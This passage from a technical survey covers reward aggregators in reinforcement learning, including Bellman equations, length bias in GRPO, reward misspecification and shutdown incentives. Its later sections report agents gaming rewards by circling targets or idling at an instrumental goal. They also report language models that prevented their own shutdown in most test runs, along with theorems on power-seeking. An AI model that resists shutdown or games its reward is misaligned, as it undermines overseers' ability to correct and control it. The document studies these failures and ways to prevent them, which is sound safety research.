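The calculation starts at the end of the run and works backwards. For the discounted maximum, the initial value is −∞, the update turns a reward r and a result m into max(r, γm), and the final step returns the result unchanged. The mean needs more than one number, because the weight of a new reward depends on how many others there are. Its intermediate result is a count n and a sum s, both initially 0. The update adds 1 to n and r to s, and the final step divides s by n.

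Here is the calculation for the rewards 3, 0, 10 with γ = 0.9:

| | Discounted maximum | Mean: count and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Initial value | −∞ | 0 and 0 |
| After adding the 10 | 10 | 1 and 10 |
| After adding the 0 | 9 | 2 and 10 |
| After adding the 3 | 8.1 | 3 and 13 |
| Score | 8.1 | 13/3 ≈ 4.33 |

Let r ▷ m be the update and T(s) the result for a run that starts in state s. With deterministic transitions, T(s) = r(s, π(s)) ▷ T(s′), which is the Bellman equation for this aggregator. A learning algorithm can use it by storing T in place of the usual value. For the variance, T consists of a count, a sum and a sum of squares. The median has no exact update with a fixed number of stored values, so the method doesn't cover it.

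Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution if the update is a contraction, meaning that updating two results with the same reward always reduces the distance between them by at least a fixed factor. For the discounted maximum with a discount factor of 0.9, results of 10 and 8 become 9 and 7.2 when the new reward is low, and they become equal when it is above 9. Without the discount, a low reward leaves them at 10 and 8, so the proof no longer applies.

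Discounting can also change what the agent prefers. A run with a reward of 2 at every step has a minimum of 2 however long it is, but after 20 steps with γ = 0.9 its discounted minimum is 0.27. An agent that maximises the discounted minimum therefore does better by ending the run early.

Choosing actions raises another problem. The theorem about optimal values assumes that one policy is best from every state, but for the mean there may be no such policy. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 and then chooses between a single reward of 5 and four rewards of 4. The single reward has the higher mean from the point of choice (5 against 4) but the lower mean over the whole run (2.5 against 3.2). The modified Q-learning algorithm learns a value of 3.2 for the start, but its policy then takes the single reward and scores 2.5. Even in this deterministic example, the agent needs to know the count and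 sum of its rewards so far to choose correctly.

### Three conditions for a Bellman equation

Rosas and colleagues give three conditions that together guarantee a Bellman equation when outcomes are uncertain:

- **Dynamics.** The probabilities of the next state depend on the history only through a summary that the agent can update at each step. In an MDP, the current state is such a summary.
- **Return.** The score of a run combines the scores of its steps with an associative operation, which means that the grouping doesn't matter. Each step's score may depend on the past, but again only through an updatable summary.
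- **Treatment of chance.** Averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. And if u is a known score and Y is the random score of the rest of the run, the average of u combined with Y depends only on u and the average of Y.

The expected discounted sum meets all three, since E[u + Y] = u + E[Y]. The total reward Z also meets them under the risk-sensitive average (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)].

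The expected maximum in an MDP meets the conditions on dynamics and return, because taking the larger of two numbers is associative. It also allows averaging in stages, but it fails the remaining requirement about chance. Suppose the best reward so far is 4. If the best later reward is always 5, the expected maximum is 5. If the best later reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average is still 5, but the expected maximum is ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7. No formula that uses only 4 and the average 5 can give both 5 and 7.

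Rewards of 0 and 1 are an exception. If the agent has already received a reward of 1, the maximum is 1 whatever follows. Otherwise, the maximum is Y, whose average is E[Y]. The ordinary equations for the probability of reaching a goal therefore work without a record of past rewards.

### Storing the best reward so far

The usual fix is to add the best reward so far, m, to the state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) then replaces each reward r after the first with its improvement on m, max(0, r − m). For example, the rewards 3, 1, 7, 5 become 3, 0, 4, 0, which add up to the maximum, 7. The objective is now an ordinary sum, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

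This changes the reward, but every policy keeps the same expected score in runs that end, so no threshold is involved. If the algorithm also discounts the improvements, the scores are no longer equal. The same construction works for any function of a finite list of rewards. Each step's reward is the change in the score of the list so far, and the state stores whatever the agent needs to compute that change. For the mean, the state stores two numbers. In the worst case it has to store the whole list, which is rarely practical.

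Nägele and colleagues show why the agent needs the extra state, using a two-step problem where it maximises the expected minimum reward. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The gamble is better after a 1, with an expected minimum of 0.7 against 0, but the safe action is better after a −1, with −1 against −1.1. The best policy makes these choices and has an expected minimum of −0.15.

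With Cui and Yu's 2023 method, which changes only the update rule, the agent always takes the safe action and scores −0.5. The method's estimate for the gamble, −0.2, is the expected value of min(r, 0), so the calculation must have used 0 as the value after the last step. With +∞, the correct initial value for a minimum, the gamble would be worth 0.7 and the agent would always take it, scoring −0.2. The missing memory accounts for only the remaining 0.05 of the loss.

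### Bellman equations for safety and reachability

Control engineers often need to know whether a system can reach a target set or stay out of an unsafe one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability determines this by solving a partial differential equation, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers have therefore looked for Bellman equations that a learning algorithm could solve approximately.

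Let g(x) be negative when the state x is in the target set and zero or positive elsewhere. If V(x) is the lowest g that the agent can ever reach from x, it can reach the target exactly when V(x) is negative. With deterministic transitions to a next state x′,

V(x) = min{ g(x), minₐ V(x′) }.

Like the earlier equation for waiting at no cost, this one can have more than one solution. If the agent can only stay where it is, at a state with g = 1, the equation is again V = min{1, V}. One solution is V = −5, which would wrongly indicate that the agent can reach the target.

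A discount factor removes the false solutions. According to El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, earlier work by Akametalu and colleagues obtained a contraction in this way, but its values no longer matched the original reachability question exactly. El-Hajj and colleagues start from a different discounted value, due to Choi and colleagues, which is the lowest value of γᵗg(xₜ) over the run. They work in continuous time. With one time step per update, the equation is

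V(x) = min{ g(x), γ minₐ V(x′) }.

Since γᵗ is positive, discounting never changes the sign of g, and V(x) is still negative exactly when the agent can reach the target.

The update is a contraction. Taking a minimum never enlarges a difference, so if two estimates of V differ by at most e, their updates differ by at most γe. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting estimate. After k rounds, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. In the example with γ = 0.9, the only solution of V = min{1, 0.9V} is 0. El-Hajj and colleagues also prove that the equation's bounded solution is the same as the one from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

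The proof guarantees the right values in the limit, but an estimate can have the wrong sign if the designer stops earlier. If the estimate in the example starts at −5, it becomes −4.5, −4.05 and so on, and its sign is wrong after every round. Starting from g avoids this, because a negative estimate after k rounds then means that the agent can reach the target within k steps. The test must also be for values strictly below 0, because over an endless run every state that can't reach the target has a value of 0, and testing for "at most 0" would accept every state.

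Discounting also makes distant targets hard to detect. If g is −1 in a target 100 steps away and γ = 0.9, the value is only −0.00003, and a small error in a neural network's estimate could change the sign.

These results cover deterministic systems. With random transitions, the expected minimum fails the condition on chance for the same reason as the expected maximum. El-Hajj and colleagues' learning method also computes its targets from a known model of the system, so it doesn't yet learn from an unknown environment.

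### Experiments in grids and simulated robots

Tang and colleagues tested four aggregators with Q-learning in a 3 × 4 grid, where each step gives a small negative reward that varies by location and the goal gives a positive one. Under the discounted maximum, the agent ignored the negative step rewards and took a short path, because only delay lowers the value of the goal reward. The discounted minimum made the agent more cautious, and the mean led it to maximise reward per step.

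They then modified TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, for physics simulations of a lunar lander, a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a four-legged robot (Ant). They trained agents with four random seeds and used the discounted sum as the baseline.

| Objective | Lunar lander | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Lands smoothly | Does well on most measures | Walks steadily |
| Discounted maximum | Thrusts hard and risks crashing | Moves aggressively and loses its balance | Goes too fast and rolls over |
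| Minimum | Descends cautiously | Doesn't use its motors and falls | Stays low and collapses |
| Discounted sum minus variance | Stays in the air until the run ends | Moves steadily for slightly less reward | Moves steadily and lasts longer |

The designers of these environments chose the rewards to be summed, and the same rewards can encourage different behaviour under other aggregators. Hopper's lowest rewards typically come from the penalty for using its motors, so an agent that maximises the minimum reward stops using them. Hopper then falls, which ends the run without adding a lower reward.

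Nägele and colleagues used the maximum to limit the lander's top speed, which a designer might want to do. They trained agents with PPO in random wind to maximise the total reward minus a multiple of the highest speed in the run. The baseline instead subtracted a multiple of the squared speed at every step. Over a range of multiples, with five agents for each, penalising the highest speed consistently gave a better trade-off between reward and top speed.

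They also trained agents to search for low-cost solutions, where only the best one found during the run matters. One task was to simplify ZX-diagrams, which are graphs that represent quantum processes. One agent was rewarded for the sum of its improvements, which depends only on the final diagram, and another for the smallest diagram it found. The first needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance, probably because the second can make a diagram larger for a while without a penalty.

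The benefit depended on the task. In five tasks that involved preparing quantum states, average performance over training was 3 to 62 per cent higher than with the sum. In five tasks that involved finding error-correcting codes, the difference was below 0.3 per cent. In runs of many hundreds of steps, learning started slowly, perhaps because most steps brought no improvement and so no reward.

### Experiments with investment portfolios

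Both groups trained agents to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the mean of an investment's returns divided by their standard deviation. The agents split their money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. In each of ten periods, they trained on five years of data, and the final test came two years after the training data ended. The baseline, DiffSharpe, used a per-step reward that approximates the change in the ratio.

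| Test-year Sharpe ratio | DiffSharpe | Exact ratio with stored statistics | Recursive update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nägele and colleagues | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 | – |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.29 ± 1.22 | 0.48 ± 0.79 | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

In the first group's experiment, maximising the exact ratio raised the score in the training years from 10.51 to 13.33 but didn't improve it in the test years. The agents had overfitted to the training years, which a more accurate objective doesn't prevent.

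The recursive update has a much higher mean, but its lead of 0.64 over the stored-statistics method is smaller than either method's standard deviation over five seeds. Both methods target the exact ratio, so the lead is more evidence about how they train than about the objective. Tang and colleagues also tuned PPO's settings for this task, which may explain part of the lead.

They note that, because PPO's policy is random, the version of PPO in their experiments in effect maximises the aggregate of the expected rewards instead of the expected aggregate. They criticise the same swap in Quah and Quek's early method for peak reward. They argue that both quantities can be useful, and suggest learning the whole distribution of results when the designer wants the expected aggregate.

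### When the update ignores the reward

For a prefix-independent objective, the update has to discard the reward, so r ▷ m = m, and the Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The true values satisfy this equation, but so does any constant. If an agent stays in one state with a reward of 5 forever, the limsup is 5, but the equation reduces to V = V. An algorithm that starts with every estimate at 0 will keep them all at 0, whatever rewards it observes. The initial value of the recursion can't help, because an endless run has no last step at which to apply it. Storing past rewards in the state doesn't help either, because no finite number of rewards affects the score.

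For the limsup and liminf, the designer can supply the missing information by computing the score of each end component from a model, as described earlier. The equation then propagates those scores to the other states. For the long-run average, the earlier optimality equation with the unknown rate ρ restores the reward term. The count-and-sum update for the mean can't replace that equation in an endless run, because the count never stops growing.

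## How the objective shows in the behaviour of trained agents

A badly chosen objective often leads to recognisable behaviour, such as circling a target without finishing the task, but a bug or too little training can cause the same behaviour. To find the cause, the designer can change one part of the objective, retrain, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For faults that may appear only in more capable agents, such as resisting shutdown, much of the evidence consists of theorems about optimal policies, and trained agents may not behave optimally.

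### Circling for repeated reward

Suppose a boat-racing agent gets a reward of 1 for each target it hits, and it can hit the same target every 10 steps by driving in a circle. The discounted return from circling is γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰), which is about 9.5 for γ = 0.99 and about 99 for γ = 0.999. The agent will circle unless finishing the race gives a higher return. If the objective is long-run average reward, circling beats a single reward of any size.

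*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two well-known cases. Amodei and Clark reported in 2016 that an agent in a boat race kept hitting the same targets and never completed the lap. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and the agent learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

To test whether repeated rewards are making the agent circle instead of finishing, the designer can reward each target only once per run and record in the state which targets the agent has hit. If the agent then finishes, the repeated rewards were the cause. If it still circles, it may not have learned the way to the finish.

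A method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 rewards progress without giving the agent an incentive to circle. The agent receives a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) ≥ 0 measures the progress made in state s. Over n steps, the discounted rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so a loop that returns to its starting state yields a total of zero or less.

### Ending an episode early or prolonging it

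Training code usually gives the end of an episode a value of 0. This favours ending the episode when the remaining rewards are negative and continuing when they are positive. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and finishing a task after 40 steps gives 20. Finishing the task gives a total of −20, so an agent that can end the episode after one step, for a total of −1, will do that instead. If each step gives a reward of 1, the agent has a reason to delay finishing.

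With a penalty for running time, Tian and Yang's scripts could score higher by crashing immediately than by making a slow but genuine attempt. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, instead observed agents prolonging their runs. The agents collected coins in a small grid containing a button that delayed the end of the run. Those trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button with probability close to 1, because they could then reach a more valuable coin. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the designer wanted longer runs.

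To test whether the value of ending is responsible, the designer can add a constant c to every reward. This changes the total reward of a T-step run by cT, so a positive c favours longer runs and a negative c favours shorter ones. The designer can then repeat the test with an absorbing final state, which the agent never leaves and which also gives a reward of c at every step. This makes every run endless, so under a fixed discount factor the constant shouldn't change the agent's choice. If the constant changes the agent's behaviour only in the first test, the value of ending is the cause.

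Time limits can cause a similar problem. Training code often stops a run after a fixed number of steps even though the real task would continue. If the learning algorithm treats this as a true ending, it gives the next state a value of 0. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the target for the last step is then 1 instead of 100. The algorithm should keep γV(s′) in the target when only the training run stops. If the deadline is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time is left, as it does in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026). A simple test is to double the training limit. If the task has no deadline, the agent's early behaviour should not change.

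### Neglecting distant harm

An agent that discounts will accept a gain of g now in exchange for a harm of H after n steps if γⁿH < g. For a gain of 1 and a harm of 100, it accepts the trade when the harm is at least 44 steps away for γ = 0.9, 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 steps for γ = 0.999.

The designer can place the same harm at several distances in a small environment and find the distance at which the agent starts to accept it. If discounting is the cause, reducing 1 − γ tenfold should make that distance about ten times longer. If the distance doesn't change, training runs may be ending before the harm occurs, so the agent never experiences it. Longer runs would help in that case, but raising γ alone would not.

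Trained agents provide less evidence for this sign. Safety costs fell with AdaGamma's high learned discount factor, which is consistent with the sign, but those costs varied widely between runs.

### Deliberately short horizons in language models

When a language model learns to solve problems, each action is usually one token (a word or part of a word), and the only reward comes after the complete answer. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward whatever its length. With a lower γ, a longer correct answer earns less.

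*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested discounting on mathematics problems. On average, the discounted models gave shorter answers than the undiscounted ones and were equally accurate. The accuracy matched partly because the researchers considered only values of γ that gave at least the undiscounted model's training accuracy, then reported the one with the shortest answers. They warn that too strong a discount favours short answers even when this reduces success.

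Suppose a 500-token answer is correct with probability 0.6 and a 1,000-token answer with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.999 per token, the short answer scores about 0.36 and the long one 0.33. With γ = 0.9999, they score about 0.57 and 0.81. A designer who wants to shorten answers should therefore check accuracy separately on problems that need long ones.

Discounting also pushes agents that work over many turns to finish sooner. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax". An extra turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn. With γ = 0.95, ten turns spent rereading files reduce the value of the final reward by 40 per cent. In the experiments, discounting shortened runs at all three levels of task difficulty.

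### Dividing by the length of an answer

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can affect answer length even with γ = 1, because its standard version divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's number of tokens. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

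*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that this division by answer length creates a bias. The model favours shorter correct answers, which get more reinforcement per token, and longer wrong answers, which get a smaller penalty per token. Many open-source implementations of PPO use the same division. The bias may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew longer during training.

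GRPO with this division is not a reward-per-cost objective, although it resembles one. Suppose half of the answers are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table compares the weight that GRPO gives each token with the net score under a true ratio objective, which here deducts 0.001 for each token in every answer.

| Answer | GRPO weight per token | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.9 |
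| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 |

Both columns favour short correct answers, but they rank the wrong answers in opposite orders. A true ratio objective penalises a long wrong answer more, because it used more tokens and earned nothing. GRPO subtracts the mean reward before it divides, so a wrong answer has a negative numerator, and dividing by a larger length brings the result closer to 0. This is also how the agent in the earlier example raised its ratio by incurring unnecessary costs.

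Experiments support the mechanism, but the size of the effect depends on the algorithm. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used correct answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212. This is a small sample from early in training.

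*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the length bias modest in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. The bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that discards more of the data from each update. Correct answers then dominate, and the model's answers become steadily shorter. Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately can reveal opposite trends that an average over all answers would hide. Retraining with a fixed divisor in place of the answer's length shows how much of the change in length the division caused.

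### A small reward on the way to the goal

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives an example in which a small error in the reward produces the worst possible policy. It comes from the paper by Marklund and colleagues and has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with probability ε per step.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
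- The terminal goal has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest long-run average reward. The best policy always moves on. It spends a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time in each goal state, so its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, so its average is −1.

Now suppose the training reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20 instead of −1. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the averages are:

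| Policy | True reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the training reward stays at the instrumental goal because, although the terminal goal gives 20 times as much reward per visit, each visit requires about 100 steps of waiting. The agent stays there whenever the training reward p at the instrumental goal is above εM/(1 + ε), which here is 0.99, or about 1 per cent of M.

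The failure also depends on the aggregator. Under a discounted sum, the agent moves on if

M(1 − γ + γε) > p(1 + γε).

With p = 5, this holds for γ below about 0.959, so an agent with γ = 0.95 behaves as intended, while one with γ = 0.99 gets stuck. A higher γ could correct the behaviour of the patrol robot described earlier, but here it causes the failure, so raising γ doesn't always make a substitute objective safer.

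Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this environment, with training rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the relative future reward that an optimal policy would earn from there. For any fixed share of value, however small, the optimal policy for the training reward earns an average true reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a share of just over 2 per cent is enough. The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away.

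Such mixtures can arise when a system learns a reward from human choices. People may prefer a short clip in which the agent approaches the goal because they expect success later. A standard method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip, so it interprets their expectations as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues show that when all comparisons are between single transitions from the same state, the method recovers the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck for any M above about 1.01.

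They connect the theory to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder, where it could keep collecting the learned reward. That reward probably wasn't an exact mixture of the kind in the theorem.

Based on the theory, the designer can check the reward before training by listing the states where the agent can remain and comparing the training reward for staying in each with the average reward for completing the task repeatedly. The risk that the agent will stay in an intermediate state instead of completing the task is greatest when the main reward is hard to earn again and the intermediate state is easy to revisit.

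### Power-seeking and the discount factor

An agent can't earn further reward by acting once it is switched off, so many objectives give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study when optimal policies avoid shutdown. They define a state's power as, roughly, the average optimal value from that state over many reward functions. They then reassign a reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way and compare how many of the resulting reward functions make each action optimal.

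A simple example shows the role of the discount factor. An agent can shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any room for ever. Let s be the reward per step after shutdown, c the reward in the corridor and m the highest reward in any room. If m is at least c, the agent chooses shutdown when

s > (1 − γ)c + γm.

Suppose all the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. With γ = 0, the agent compares only s and c, so shutdown is optimal with probability ½. Under the long-run average, it compares s with the best of nine rooms, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/10. For a single reward function with s = 0.8, c = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the optimal choice changes from shutdown to the corridor as γ rises past about 0.86.

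The theorems of Turner and colleagues follow this pattern:

- For every γ, more reward functions favour keeping options open, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one. Few environments are so symmetrical.
- Under the long-run average, only the places where the agent can end up matter, so the result covers many more environments. If there are several places to stay, most reward functions favour ending somewhere other than the shutdown state.
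- For γ close to 1, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, but they don't prove it.

Blackwell's result connects the last two cases for any one reward function, but it doesn't show how common shutdown avoidance is at a particular γ such as 0.99.

The theorems also don't imply that an optimal agent always takes the route with the most power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability only 1/3. They acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, that many real tasks are only partly observable, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

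Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extend the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider a new situation in which shutdown is optimal for some learned reward function. If we swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning, shutdown is no longer optimal, provided γ is high enough. For example, suppose the shutdown state has reward 1 and the other state has reward 0.9. The agent needs ten steps to reach the other state, gets no reward on the way, and can stay there. After the swap, avoiding shutdown is better if γ¹⁰ > 0.9, which means γ above about 0.9895. If there are many such states, each reward function that makes shutdown optimal has many swapped versions that do not.

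This makes shutdown avoidance likely only if training is equally likely to produce each of these reward functions. Thorstad (2026) rejects that assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Trained models generalise from familiar situations to similar new ones, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another kind. Similarly, a model may learn from other requests that it should comply with a request to shut down. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it means we can't determine how probable the behaviour is by counting reward functions.

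Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved a series of problems and learned partway through that continuing would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, prevented the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a later test of three leading models, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the behaviour. These tests show that trained models can resist shutdown, but they don't isolate the effect of the discount factor.

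A short horizon would weaken the incentive to avoid shutdown without removing it. Suppose continuing earns 1 per step from the next step onwards and shutdown earns nothing. The agent would give up as much as γ/(1 − γ) in immediate reward to avoid shutdown, which is 99 for γ = 0.99, 9 for γ = 0.9 and 1 for γ = 0.5. But lower discount factors also make the agent neglect distant harm. The experiments on language models trained with discounting measured accuracy and answer length, so they don't show whether such training makes a model easier to shut down.

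### A reward for varying the length of runs

Thornley and colleagues try to remove the preference for longer runs directly. They want an agent to choose at random between short and long runs and then do as well as possible within the chosen length. An aggregator that scores each run separately can't make a random choice score better than the best fixed choice, so their reward depends on several runs together.

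The agent repeats the same task in a series of "mini-episodes" without remembering the earlier ones. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c gives a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of available run lengths, and a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the current length. The divisor m is the highest total coin value available at that length, so a perfect run earns the same reward before the discount at every length. The method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

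With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent has chosen the long run in all of the first ten mini-episodes. The reward for another long run is then multiplied by 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the reward for a short run by 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69. Over 64 mini-episodes, an agent that always chooses the long run and collects everything available earns a total reward of about 19. One that flips a fair coin each time earns about 67 on average. Alternating would earn a similar amount, but the agent can't alternate without memory.

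Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward chooses all available lengths with equal probability and collects the best coins for each length. The trained agents came close to this in the main gridworld. They pressed the delay button about half the time and then collected the best coin they could reach. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as agents trained with an ordinary reward.

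In practice, the designer may not know the divisor m, so Thornley and colleagues left it out and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. For values between 0.1 and 10, the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a measure of its randomness, stayed above 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. But at an entropy of 0.5, the agent still chooses one length about 89 per cent of the time.

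Cullen and colleagues studied whether the behaviour carries over to new tasks. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of similar choices. In the table, "usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects for the length it chose, and "neutrality" is the entropy of its choice of length.

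| Training method | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, an actor-critic method | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| RLOO, for the language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

In the new gridworlds, the PPO agents were 11 per cent more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, and the A2C agents were 18 per cent more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduced overfitting. The language model chose from five written options, a much easier task than finding a route through a grid.

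These experiments measure how agents choose between run lengths when the result of each choice is certain. They don't directly show that an agent would accept shutdown. To get from these results to shutdown, Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent willing to let a coin flip decide between two run lengths has no reason to give anything up to bias the coin, so it should not give anything up to make shutdown less likely. They describe this argument as somewhat speculative.

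Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while a perfectly neutral one collects 50.5 on average. Both agents have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thornley and colleagues say their method needs little extra training, but that claim does not cover the coins the agent gives up.

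Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They define usefulness differently because an agent that always chose the longer run might resist shutdown. In uncertain environments, they expect a suitably trained agent to treat the chance of each run length as fixed and try to do well at every length. That could preserve much of its performance if it can't control when it stops. But when prolonging the run is part of the job, as when a robot must recharge to finish its work, indifference to run length could make the agent less useful.
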